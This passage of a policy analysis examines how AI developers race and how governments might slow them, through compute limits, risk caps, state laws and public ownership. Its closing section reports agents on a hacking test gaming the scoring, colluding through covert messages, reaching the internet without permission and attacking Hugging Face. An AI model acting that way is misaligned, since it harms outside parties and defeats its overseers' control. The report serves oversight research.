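The proposed formula for dividing the bill is a weak point. It could use measures such as computing power and revenue, much as the American deposit insurer charges banks according to financial data. These are easy to measure, but they mostly reflect a company's size. A careful developer with many customers could owe more than a reckless one with few, so the formula would also have to include safety effort, which someone would have to assess.

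Anthropic and OpenAI both say that obeying safety rules should not automatically protect a company from lawsuits. Khan notes that OpenAI states this as a single principle and leaves lawmakers to write the standard.

### Limits on computing power

A government could also restrict what companies do with their chips instead of restricting the models. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario supplied the starting figures for Gan's model, offers several ways to do this. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that a company use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research. A company with a million chips would then have at most 50,000 left for making its models more capable.

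Auditors with wide access to the company would check the split. Safety and capability research are hard to tell apart, so the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results produced with its safety share of chips. If it secretly used those chips to improve its models, its rivals would get the improvements too. Daniel Kokotajlo, also of the AI Futures Project, gave a simpler version in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, with 80% for customers and 20% for all research.

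If a rule caps the share of its chips that a company can use for research, a breach is easier to prove than a bad judgment about risk, and officials would find it harder to single out one company. But the amount of research allowed under a fixed percentage grows with the number of chips. If a company triples its chips in a year, 5% of the new total is as much as 15% of the old one. Lifland and colleagues therefore propose that the government measure capabilities and adjust the percentages. They also concede that a constant limit causes most of its delay while models are still fairly weak, when extra time is less valuable than it would be later.

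Another proposal is to bar companies from using models less than nine months old to help with AI research. This would delay the point at which a model could sabotage the training of its successor. The ban would also slow progress most if recursive self-improvement turned out to be fast, so people who doubt that it will be fast have less reason to object.

### A cap on assessed risk

Lifland and colleagues' preferred system would regulate the danger directly. It relies on the safety case, a documented argument that a system's risk is below a stated level, which outsiders can assess. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate the chance that the company's operations over a coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe. The government would average the estimates and require the company to keep that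 average below a limit.

A company could meet the limit in whatever way was cheapest. It might slow down, or keep its speed and switch to a less efficient design whose reasoning people could read. If its staff caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, the limit would give them a strong reason to withdraw that model, which a limit on chips would not.

In the worked example, three companies at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task, with a 75% chance of AI permanently taking control. The cap would lower that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, and would allow each company an average risk of roughly 1% a month. These figures are judgments that Lifland and colleagues give "for the sake of example", and they say they are highly uncertain about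 both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment.

A monthly cap on each company's risk needs an end date or a falling limit, because a long enough period under a fixed cap becomes as dangerous as a short race. If the companies' risks are independent, a total risk of 75% over 18 months works out at about 2.5% a month for each company. With a cap of 1% a month, the total reaches 40% after 17 months. But a cap would probably slow the companies down. If the period stretched to 30 months, the total would reach nearly 60%, and the cap would have to be about 0.57% a month to keep it at 40%.

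Even 1% a month is a very high risk to permit. Lifland and colleagues compare it with the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure, one in a billion per flight hour. Spread over the hours in a month, their limit is about 14,000 times higher, and the outcome would be far worse.

The hardest part is getting trustworthy risk estimates. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 1% and 5%. The simple average is about 2%, which is over the limit, but the company would pass if the government gave enough weight to the most optimistic assessor. METR's existing risk reviews give no numerical estimate. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to press assessors for lower figures, and they accept that a hostile government could abuse a system based on opinion.

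Alek Westover goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), published on the same group's blog. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Because so much money is at stake, Westover thinks assessors would probably approve dangerous models anyway, and companies would carry on as before with official approval. Westover also objects that blocking a release may come too late, since thieves could steal a dangerous model before then. This second objection applies better to a simple release test than to Lifland and colleagues' plan, which covers a company's whole operation, but the first applies fully to both.

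For now, Westover would instead use a cruder rule, such as barring AI models made in the past six months from AI research. Lifland and colleagues would also start with simple limits and move to risk caps once assessors were ready. This order seems right, given how little anyone can measure today.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act scheduled the European Commission's enforcement powers to begin a year later. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it, so Europe already has a version of the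 power that Amodei wants.

The duty to report serious incidents is unclear. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a "serious incident" for AI systems, meaning products set up for particular uses, but not for the underlying models. A developer could therefore dispute whether it had to report a model that misbehaved in its own laboratory.

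California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both are mainly disclosure laws.

| Law | Deadline for reporting incidents | Power to withdraw a model | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | $1 million per violation |
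| RAISE Act | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A $1 million fine may be enough to make a rich company publish a document, but it would not stop the developer in the opening example, which stood to gain $3 billion by cheating. Even the maximum European fine would be only $1.8 billion for a company with $60 billion in sales.

No federal statute sets comparable duties. An executive order from early June 2026 relies on voluntary testing. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports under uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor,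 according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The main obstacle is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ban on state AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested each federal attempt since then and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a court can strike one down and Congress can override one.

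The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

Companies have a fair complaint about having to follow fifty different state laws. But Khan warns that overriding those laws is quick, while building a federal testing office takes years. If Congress overrode them before the office was ready, developers would face weaker rules than they do now. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal system was working.

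Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the patchwork of state laws will survive, but they think a federal standard is possible. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that if Congress still does nothing, states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens.

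### Whether the leaders are writing rules for themselves

When Amodei's essay appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. The worry has a sound economic basis. If testing and audits cost $30 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.3% of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 6%.

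Anthropic's framework exempts most small companies. It covers only developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Start-ups therefore don't have to meet its requirements until they become serious competitors. Khan compares the requirements to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier, and says their effect on newcomers depends on where lawmakers set the threshold and who pays.

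The companies influence the rules. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. SB 53, a less strict bill that passed a year later, mostly requires documents that the leading developers were already publishing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes the agreement among American and foreign rules to a "complex coevolution between governments and companies".

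*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a critical safety incident in wording close to that of Anthropic's framework, though both resemble California's law. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, limits preemption in almost the same words as Anthropic. The overlap doesn't show who influenced whom, and the shared passage on preemption protects states' power to regulate AI companies.

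On this evidence, leading companies have had more success getting rules that place little burden on them than getting rules that shut out rivals. Both are forms of regulatory capture, but critics usually describe the second. OpenAI's blueprint gives some reason to suspect that the company also wants light rules. Khan observes that the blueprint defines safety narrowly, leaving out harms such as fraud and job losses, and assigns much of the work to the government.

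A company can also want common limits for the reason it gives, as in the National Bureau of Economic Research model of a race that every firm expects to regret. Nobody can observe an executive's motives, but lawmakers can look at which companies a proposal would hurt. A power to block the next frontier model would hurt the leader most, and fines that rise with global revenue would hurt the largest companies. These parts of Anthropic's plan are hard to explain as attempts to shut out rivals. Proposals that impose high fixed costs on newcomers, or remove state laws before a replacement works, deserve much more suspicion.

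### Rules that arrive late

Even rules written in good faith can be out of date by the time they take effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, a little over a year before it was due to take effect. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the best models improve in that time by nearly three times as much as Fable 5.2 improved on the previous record-holder. Defining the terms of a law can take even longer. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials had not settled which incidents companies must report.

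Amodei writes that with a rigid list of requirements, the ones that matter little could easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks turn out not to be on the list. He admits that Anthropic has had this problem with its own safety policy. A company can rewrite its policy in a few weeks, but amending a law usually takes longer.

The usual answer is for Congress to set the goals and an agency to update the details. Anthropic wants a yearly review of which developers the law covers, partly because the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall. But an agency that can change its rules easily is easier to lobby, and the companies will usually know more about the technology than its staff. Khan recommends public consultation and written reasons for each change, which make it harder for companies to capture the agency but take time.

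Some rules, such as a ban on using models less than nine months old for AI research, keep pace with the frontier without anyone rewriting them, unlike a fixed limit of 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues also think the government could impose a simple limit or a temporary pause almost immediately, without waiting for better tests. Such rules would be blunt and expensive, and they would stop some harmless work. Lawmakers who want more precise rules have to start developing them well before they need them.

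## The case for public ownership or control

A regulator can forbid a company to release a model, but an owner can decide what the company builds. Some people therefore want the state to own part or all of the frontier developers, to run a developer of its own, or to direct the companies without owning them. Commentators often call all of these proposals nationalisation, although the proposals differ in who would run the research.

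| Proposal | Who owns the developers | Who directs research | Effect on the race between American companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small stake without votes | Mostly private shareholders | The companies | Almost none |
| Half the shares, with votes | The public and private shareholders equally | The companies, subject to a public veto | Slower, if the public's representatives want that |
| Public option | Private shareholders, while the state owns a separate developer | The companies and the state, each in its own laboratories | One more competitor, possibly a careful one |
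| Nationalisation | The state | The state | Ends among the companies the state takes over |
| Soft nationalisation | Private shareholders | The companies, within limits that officials tighten over time | Continues, unless officials choose to limit speed |

### A share of the profits

On 5 June 2026, President Trump said the US government might take stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He called the idea "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Five days later, he predicted that the companies would agree and that the public would become "very rich" (Reuters, *Trump says he thinks AI companies will agree to 'giving back'*, 2026).

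According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026), the remarks surprised some of the companies, but OpenAI had already been promoting the idea. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) traces it to early 2025, when Altman suggested to the administration that OpenAI could donate shares, and adds that Anthropic was not in talks. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% and had proposed that other American AI companies do the same, though Reuters could not verify the report (*OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026).

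OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would hold shares and give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, but the proposal did not settle how to fill the fund. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, notes that Altman has elsewhere suggested a yearly levy on large companies of 2.5% of their market value, paid in shares.

The US government already owns shares in Intel and IBM, but according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026), no legal mechanism exists for taking stakes in AI companies. A small stake would also be worth little per person. At a valuation of $850 billion, 5% of OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion, or about $130 for each American.

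A public fund could help with economic disruption, because people who lost wages to AI would receive some of the profits. It would do very little about the race. In the earlier example, a developer gained $5 billion by skipping a month of safety testing and expected to lose $2 billion from the added risk. If the public owned 5% of the company but had no votes, the private shareholders would gain $4.75 billion and expect to lose $1.9 billion, so they would still skip the month. A 50% stake would halve both original figures and lead to the same choice. In general, if a company's expected profit at safety level *s* is *π*(*s*) and its private owners keep a fraction *k* of it, they choose *s* to maximise *kπ*(*s*), and the best *s* is the same for any *k* above zero.

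Altman's yearly levy could even make companies hurry slightly more. It would cut existing shareholders' portion of a company to about 78% after ten years, so later profits would be worth less to them. A company that discounted future money at 5% a year would behave as if the rate were about 7.5%.

A stake can also change how the government behaves. S. Yash Kalash of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, supports small public stakes but fears that a state that profits from a company will be slower to investigate it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes shares with few or no votes, held in a separate fund that the ministries regulating or buying AI could not control. The stake would not protect the companies from antitrust law, liability or safety rules.

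These safeguards seem necessary, because a developer might otherwise see the shares as a cheap way to buy favour. If it expected strict regulation to reduce its value by 20%, giving away 5% to avoid the regulation would be a good deal.

### Half the votes

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants a much larger stake with voting power. On 18 June 2026, he introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a yearly payout of 5% would give every American more than $1,000.

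According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, seven commissioners would control the shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. One seat would go to an expert in AI safety, and no party could hold more than four seats. Companies such as Google would have to separate their AI business from their other businesses within 90 days.

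The commission would use its votes to block harmful decisions. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, also asked for equal representation on each board. Executives would still direct day-to-day research. With half the votes, the commission could stop a plan but could not impose one if private shareholders united against it.

The bill could slow the race because the public would own half of every large developer. In the earlier example, the developer that skips a month of testing gains $5 billion, but $4 billion of that comes from rivals that the fund also half owns. The fund therefore gains only half of the remaining $1 billion, or $0.5 billion. The added risk costs the four companies $2 billion each in expected value, so the fund's share of the loss is $4 billion. A commission that cared only about money would therefore vote for the month of testing. Competition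 authorities normally object when one shareholder owns large parts of several rivals, because the rivals may compete less hard, but here weaker competition would be the main benefit.

But the commission would also have reasons to favour speed. If a slowdown cut the fund's value by a fifth, the yearly payment would fall from about $1,060 a person to $850, and voters would notice. The bill also tells commissioners to pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, with no obvious way to choose when these conflict.

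The payments could also weaken the veto. Developers spend most of their revenue on computing power and have little left to distribute, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to pay out 5% a year. Its holding would then fall from 50% to 47.5% after one year and to about 30% after ten. After the first sale, private shareholders voting together could outvote the commission.

Sacks called the plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Analysts The Center Square consulted expected it to put American companies at a disadvantage and push them abroad. To deter this, the bill would tax companies that move offshore if they keep the same majority of shareholders or their managers stay in the United States. But it can't stop investors from putting new money into foreign developers. It would also discourage newcomers, because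 a start-up would owe half its shares once its yearly AI sales reached $200 million.

### A public developer beside the private ones

In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Sitaraman and Pascal propose a public option in which the government would own data centres, hire AI experts and train its own models. They would combine this with regulation like that governing railways and electricity companies. For example, a company that rented out computing power might have to treat all customers alike, or stay out of developing models.

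They argue first that if the government relies on a few companies for AI, one executive can frustrate its policy, as they think Musk did when he restricted his Starlink satellite service during the war in Ukraine. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who wrote a critique of the paper, doubted that a major technology company would ever withhold a critical product over a political disagreement.

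Something fairly close to this happened in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without certain safeguards and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them, Tech Times reports. Neither side's prediction fits exactly, because Anthropic set conditions on its product but the government ended the relationship. A public developer would have given the Pentagon an alternative, which readers who approved of Anthropic's safeguards may see as a reason not to build one.

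Sitaraman and Pascal also argue for public ownership or control on safety grounds. Companies invest too little in safety research because everyone benefits from it, including those who don't fund it, and government researchers need their own frontier models to do it well. If a dangerous new ability appears, the two argue, public employees should be the first to encounter it. These employees would probably work in a closed, classified facility, they would be under less pressure to sell the model, and the government has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples.

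The last argument requires the public developer to reach dangerous abilities before the companies do, which means racing them. In the National Bureau of Economic Research model, however, a public entrant helps by putting safety ahead of speed. A public developer could hardly do both unless it had far more chips than anyone else.

Lockwood thinks that for the government, building frontier models to rival the largest companies "is not tractable, full stop". He argues that AI researchers are expensive even when they believe in the mission, and that most of the money would go toward copying existing infrastructure. He says federal supercomputing already works well with private contractors, and recommends more partnership of that kind.

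The sums officials had in mind in 2024 support his objection. The Energy Department asked for $455 million for its AI initiative, which Sitaraman and Pascal consider a step in the right direction but possibly too small. If an advanced AI chip costs $35,000, that would buy 13,000 of them, compared with the hundreds of thousands that frontier developers have, and leave nothing for buildings, electricity or staff.

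Congress could spend far more, and not every public laboratory needs to match the leading developers. Government scientists could study the best open models without paying to train them, which would be enough for much safety research and many public services. But public employees wouldn't be present when a new danger first appeared, and competition among the leading developers would continue unchanged.

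### Three reasons to nationalise

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders support nationalising the two companies only if they fail as businesses. They argue that this could well happen because frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, the best ones perform much alike, and open competitors give away models that are nearly as good.

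To benefit the public, some proponents of public ownership would divide each failed AI company into a research arm, which the government would run like a national laboratory, and a computing arm, which would operate like a water or electricity utility. Congress would oversee the research. The public could insist on open models that aren't funded by advertising, and the laboratories would decide whether to train new models based on their cost and usefulness, instead of responding to every rival's training run with a larger one.

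The race between those two companies would end, but Google, Meta and xAI would carry on and could hire researchers who left. Schneier and Sanders want to bring pay closer to civil service levels and accept that unhappy researchers may leave for private laboratories.

The plan is also poorly timed for preventing a catastrophe, because the government takes over the companies only after they fail. AI powerful enough to be very dangerous will probably be valuable enough to sell, so the companies are most likely to fail when AI is least dangerous. The exception would be if free open models bankrupted the leading companies while AI kept getting more dangerous. Even then, taking over two bankrupt companies wouldn't do much to reduce the danger, since anyone could still download the open models.

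In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), which reprints an October column, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the public should seize the AI companies without waiting for them to fail, and pay their owners nothing. He sees this as a question of sovereignty, because a few executives he considers untrustworthy control what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

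Ackerman cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. If Hubinger is even roughly right, leaving the decision to a company's board is hard to defend. Ackerman is unfair, though, when he writes that Anthropic thinks a model should be permitted to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. He bases this on Anthropic's draft bill, which would let regulators block a release only above that level. But a threshold for blocking a product doesn't make smaller harms legal, and victims could still sue.

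Seizure alone would not give the public control, however. Under the Defense Production Act, the president would make the decisions, and voters who disliked them might have to wait years for the next election. Ackerman's goal would require an institution more like Bernie Sanders's commission. If the government took all the frontier developers, the domestic race would end. It probably wouldn't restart, because few investors would fund a newcomer after seeing the government take five companies without compensation. How fast the government then developed AI would depend on who was in office.

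Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a similar conclusion on national security grounds. In *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series, he forecast that the US government would start some kind of project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to realise that the technology would decide the military balance. He also thought that no start-up could keep its models safe from Chinese spies, or should be trusted with such an important weapon.

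Aschenbrenner thought the government might not need to formally own the laboratories, though people often remember him as forecasting that the state would buy or seize them. The companies could join a common project and work for the government much as Lockheed Martin does. Security officials would direct the most important research regardless of who owned the shares. The American companies would stop racing one another because China was a more important opponent. Aschenbrenner still wanted to use some of the lead over China for safety work, and thought a government project was more likely to have such a lead.

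### Control without ownership

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued later in 2024 that a single Manhattan Project for AI was unlikely. They expected "soft nationalisation" in many small steps instead.

They described thirteen groups of measures, each ranging from ordinary regulation to something close to direct government control. Officials might begin by monitoring a developer's work and end up helping to manage it. They might first ask who its customers are and later decide whom it may serve. Other measures cover computing power, security, staff, the publication of research and the purchase of shares. When a new danger appeared, the government would choose a combination that was strong enough to deal with it and was legally and politically feasible. It would take full ownership only as a last resort.

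Cheng and Katzke had practical reasons for this prediction. Google and Meta are worth more than a trillion dollars each, and their AI laboratories are closely tied to the rest of their business. Many American officials also believe that private competition is why the United States leads. A government that can decide who uses a model and when it is released may also see little point in buying the company.

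Events since then fit this account fairly well. The government took a 10% stake in Intel in 2025. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep its most advanced models away from foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended access to them. Days later OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Reuters reports that the government lifted the restrictions on Anthropic on 30 June. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump to meet with AI companies as White House explores public stake*, a cybersecurity executive said that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had volunteered to cooperate with the administration on the president's June executive order.

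None of this required the government to own shares in the three developers. Kalash concludes that "the nationalization of AI has already begun", and counts subsidies, export controls and government contracts as part of it. That definition is too broad to be very useful, because it implies that the United States nationalised its aircraft industry long ago. The orders of June 2026 are better evidence for Kalash's conclusion, because officials decided when particular companies could offer particular products.

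The orders, which lasted weeks, covered who could use a model and when, but did not limit how fast anyone could train the next one. Cheng and Katzke had also predicted that the United States would not slow frontier development without an international agreement that included China. Soft nationalisation has so far given the government more control over the results of the race than over its speed. Officials could use the same methods to limit speed if they wanted to, so their aims matter more than the particular measures.

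The account is weakest on emergencies. The size of the companies and the legal difficulties are good reasons not to nationalise an important industry in normal times, but they might matter very little if officials believed that one company was months away from a system that could overpower the country.

### Whether merging the companies would end the race

Combining the frontier developers into one project would remove the incentive to win customers from rivals, which is central to most of the race models. In the example of the skipped month, a merged developer would gain $1 billion by skipping the test, since it has no rivals' customers to win, and would bear the whole expected loss of $8 billion. It would therefore test for the month even without a law or agreement.

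A merger would also pool safety work. Suppose each of five developers has 200 safety researchers. At present they work on five families of models, repeat many of the same experiments and keep some of the results secret. A single project could put all 1,000 to work on one family, and a team that found a way to detect deception in a model could share it with everyone immediately. However, researchers working on the same models might all miss the same problems, and government pay could drive some of them out of the field.

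Pooling the chips is more dangerous. If the five companies had equal computing power, the merged project could immediately train a model with five times as much computation as any one of them could manage. Unless somebody prevented this, the merger could produce the kind of sudden jump in capabilities that safety researchers most want to avoid.

The domestic race would be over, but foreign developers would remain, and a state may want to beat another state more than one company wants to beat another. *Racing to the Precipice* can give a rough idea of how much this matters. In the version of its model where every team knows every other team's capability, with *μ* set to 2, the chance of disaster is 25% if five American companies and one Chinese developer compete and each has an enmity of 0.2. An enmity of 0.2 means that losing to a rival is a fifth as bad as a disaster.

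If the American companies merge and nothing else changes, two teams remain and the risk falls to 10%. But if the merger turns the contest into a struggle between states, and enmity rises to 1, the risk is 42%. The merger reduces the risk only if enmity stays below about 0.56. If the companies had been more hostile to begin with, with an enmity of 0.5, the risk with six teams would already be 50%, so the merger would help even if the two states came to see defeat as equal to a disaster.

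These figures leave out the larger lead a merged project would probably have. In the model, a bigger lead leads to more safety, and a lead of 1 brings total safety even with full enmity. A project far ahead of China could therefore be careful even if it badly wanted to win. But the model assumes the leader will use its whole lead for safety, and real governments often want to keep a lead.

The original Manhattan Project is not encouraging on this point. The United States began it largely because it feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb ten weeks later. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, had left the project in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up on a bomb, but almost none of his colleagues followed him. By then the United States had other uses in mind for the bomb, including against Japan.

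Much would therefore depend on why the government merged the companies. A project like the one Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggest could slow down, because its purpose would be to serve the public at a reasonable cost. Aschenbrenner's version seems more likely to attract political support, since national security has justified most of the control the US government has taken so far, but it also gives the government the strongest reason to hurry. Congress could write a limit on risk into the law that created such a project, but officials who had merged the companies to beat China would then have to enforce that limit on themselves.

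## Whether competition has made developers less careful

Most proposals for changing the race assume that rivalry makes AI developers take risks they would otherwise avoid. The race models show how this could happen, but finding out whether it does requires looking at how people and companies behave when they have rivals.

### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and had each play a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them forward 1.0 step, and an unsafe one, which took them forward 1.5 steps and earned them slightly more straight away. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they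 were level.

Playing unsafe was faster, but a winner who had done so could lose everything. For a winner who had played unsafe in every round, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For one who had done so in a third of the rounds, it was a third of that. Players who lost the race faced no such risk.

Under these rules, a player can gain a lot by taking a little risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always play safe tie with 59 points each, including the small payments along the way. If one of them plays unsafe once, that player wins with about 110 points. Even in the 90% group, the player has only a 10% chance of losing those points, and so can expect about 99.

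Of 471 recruits, 340 finished the experiment. The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance, and the data didn't support them. People took no less risk when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and a gambling task they did beforehand did not predict how they would play. A third group, added later with a maximum of 10%, seems to have taken more risk than the others. (One caption in the paper states the opposite, but the test statistics and regressions point this way.)

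The finding in the paper's title comes from exploring the data afterwards. The strongest pattern was imitation. When a rival had just played unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same roughly doubled. Falling behind had a less clear effect. If both players had just played safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in a version that left out each player's opening move (*p* = 0.113).

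The effect also depends on what the player had just done. In the estimates, players who had just made an unsafe move were slightly more likely to keep taking risks if they were ahead than if they were behind. A simpler regression that treated all these situations alike found no tendency for trailing players to take more risk. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a reckless rival than that falling behind makes them reckless.

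The experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful, because every participant had a rival. To test that, the researchers would need a second group playing the same game alone, perhaps against a clock.

### Language models in the same race

In August, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 17% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose it 83% of the time. The human players had chosen it 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, so two models from one company could differ a lot.

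The study then extended the race to as many as five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. These are the shares of unsafe moves:

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Risk-taking rose with a fourth company and fell with a fifth. GPT-5.4-nano's increase from 54% against one rival to 84% against two may not be an effect of competition, because the larger races had no matching two-player version, and adding players also changed the payments and lengthened the prompt.

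The wording of the prompt mattered more than the number of rivals. Pham and colleagues gave the models six descriptions of the company's executive, each with a different appetite for risk. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

Some models may not have understood the game. In the study's main comprehension test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time and calculated an expected payoff only 17% of the time. The study's results would matter if companies let AI agents decide how much testing to do, but they are very weak evidence about what executives do.

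### What a game can tell us about a company

The human experiment shows that ordinary people, whether or not they like gambling, will take large risks with their own winnings when a small lead decides who gets the prize. That counts against the idea that only reckless people would run a dangerous race. Games like this are also a cheap way to test remedies, for example by letting some pairs sign a binding agreement before they start.

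But the game leaves out the main problem in the race models, which is that a developer's carelessness can harm everyone else. In the experiment, a setback harmed only the winner. Participants also just chose between two options on a screen, whereas a company has lawyers, customers and employees who can object to its decisions.

The players could also see each other's last move and accumulated risk. Real developers can't see how long a rival is testing its next model or how many warnings it has ignored. If people mostly copy what they see, better information could move developers toward their rivals' level of care, whether high or low. Without that information, a developer may assume its rivals are being careless.

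### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented failure of care at a frontier developer is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

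OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill that each was supposed to take alone. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents that got one began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

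Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not realise their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed in July that unknown AI models had hacked it.

OpenAI had failed to act on earlier signs. About a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, an internal team had seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The staff on call traced the June alarm to agents using such a board, but decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI later wrote that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

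In September, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the article, which The Straits Times republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said the company added no security measures as a result.

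OpenAI's spokesman said the company takes security concerns seriously but needed to move faster on safety, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation.

### Rivalry, or something else

The executives' reply is the most direct evidence that moving faster meant taking less care. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, blames a greedy company. According to the newsletter Obsolete, it is probably no accident that OpenAI's lapses came after it had fallen behind Anthropic.

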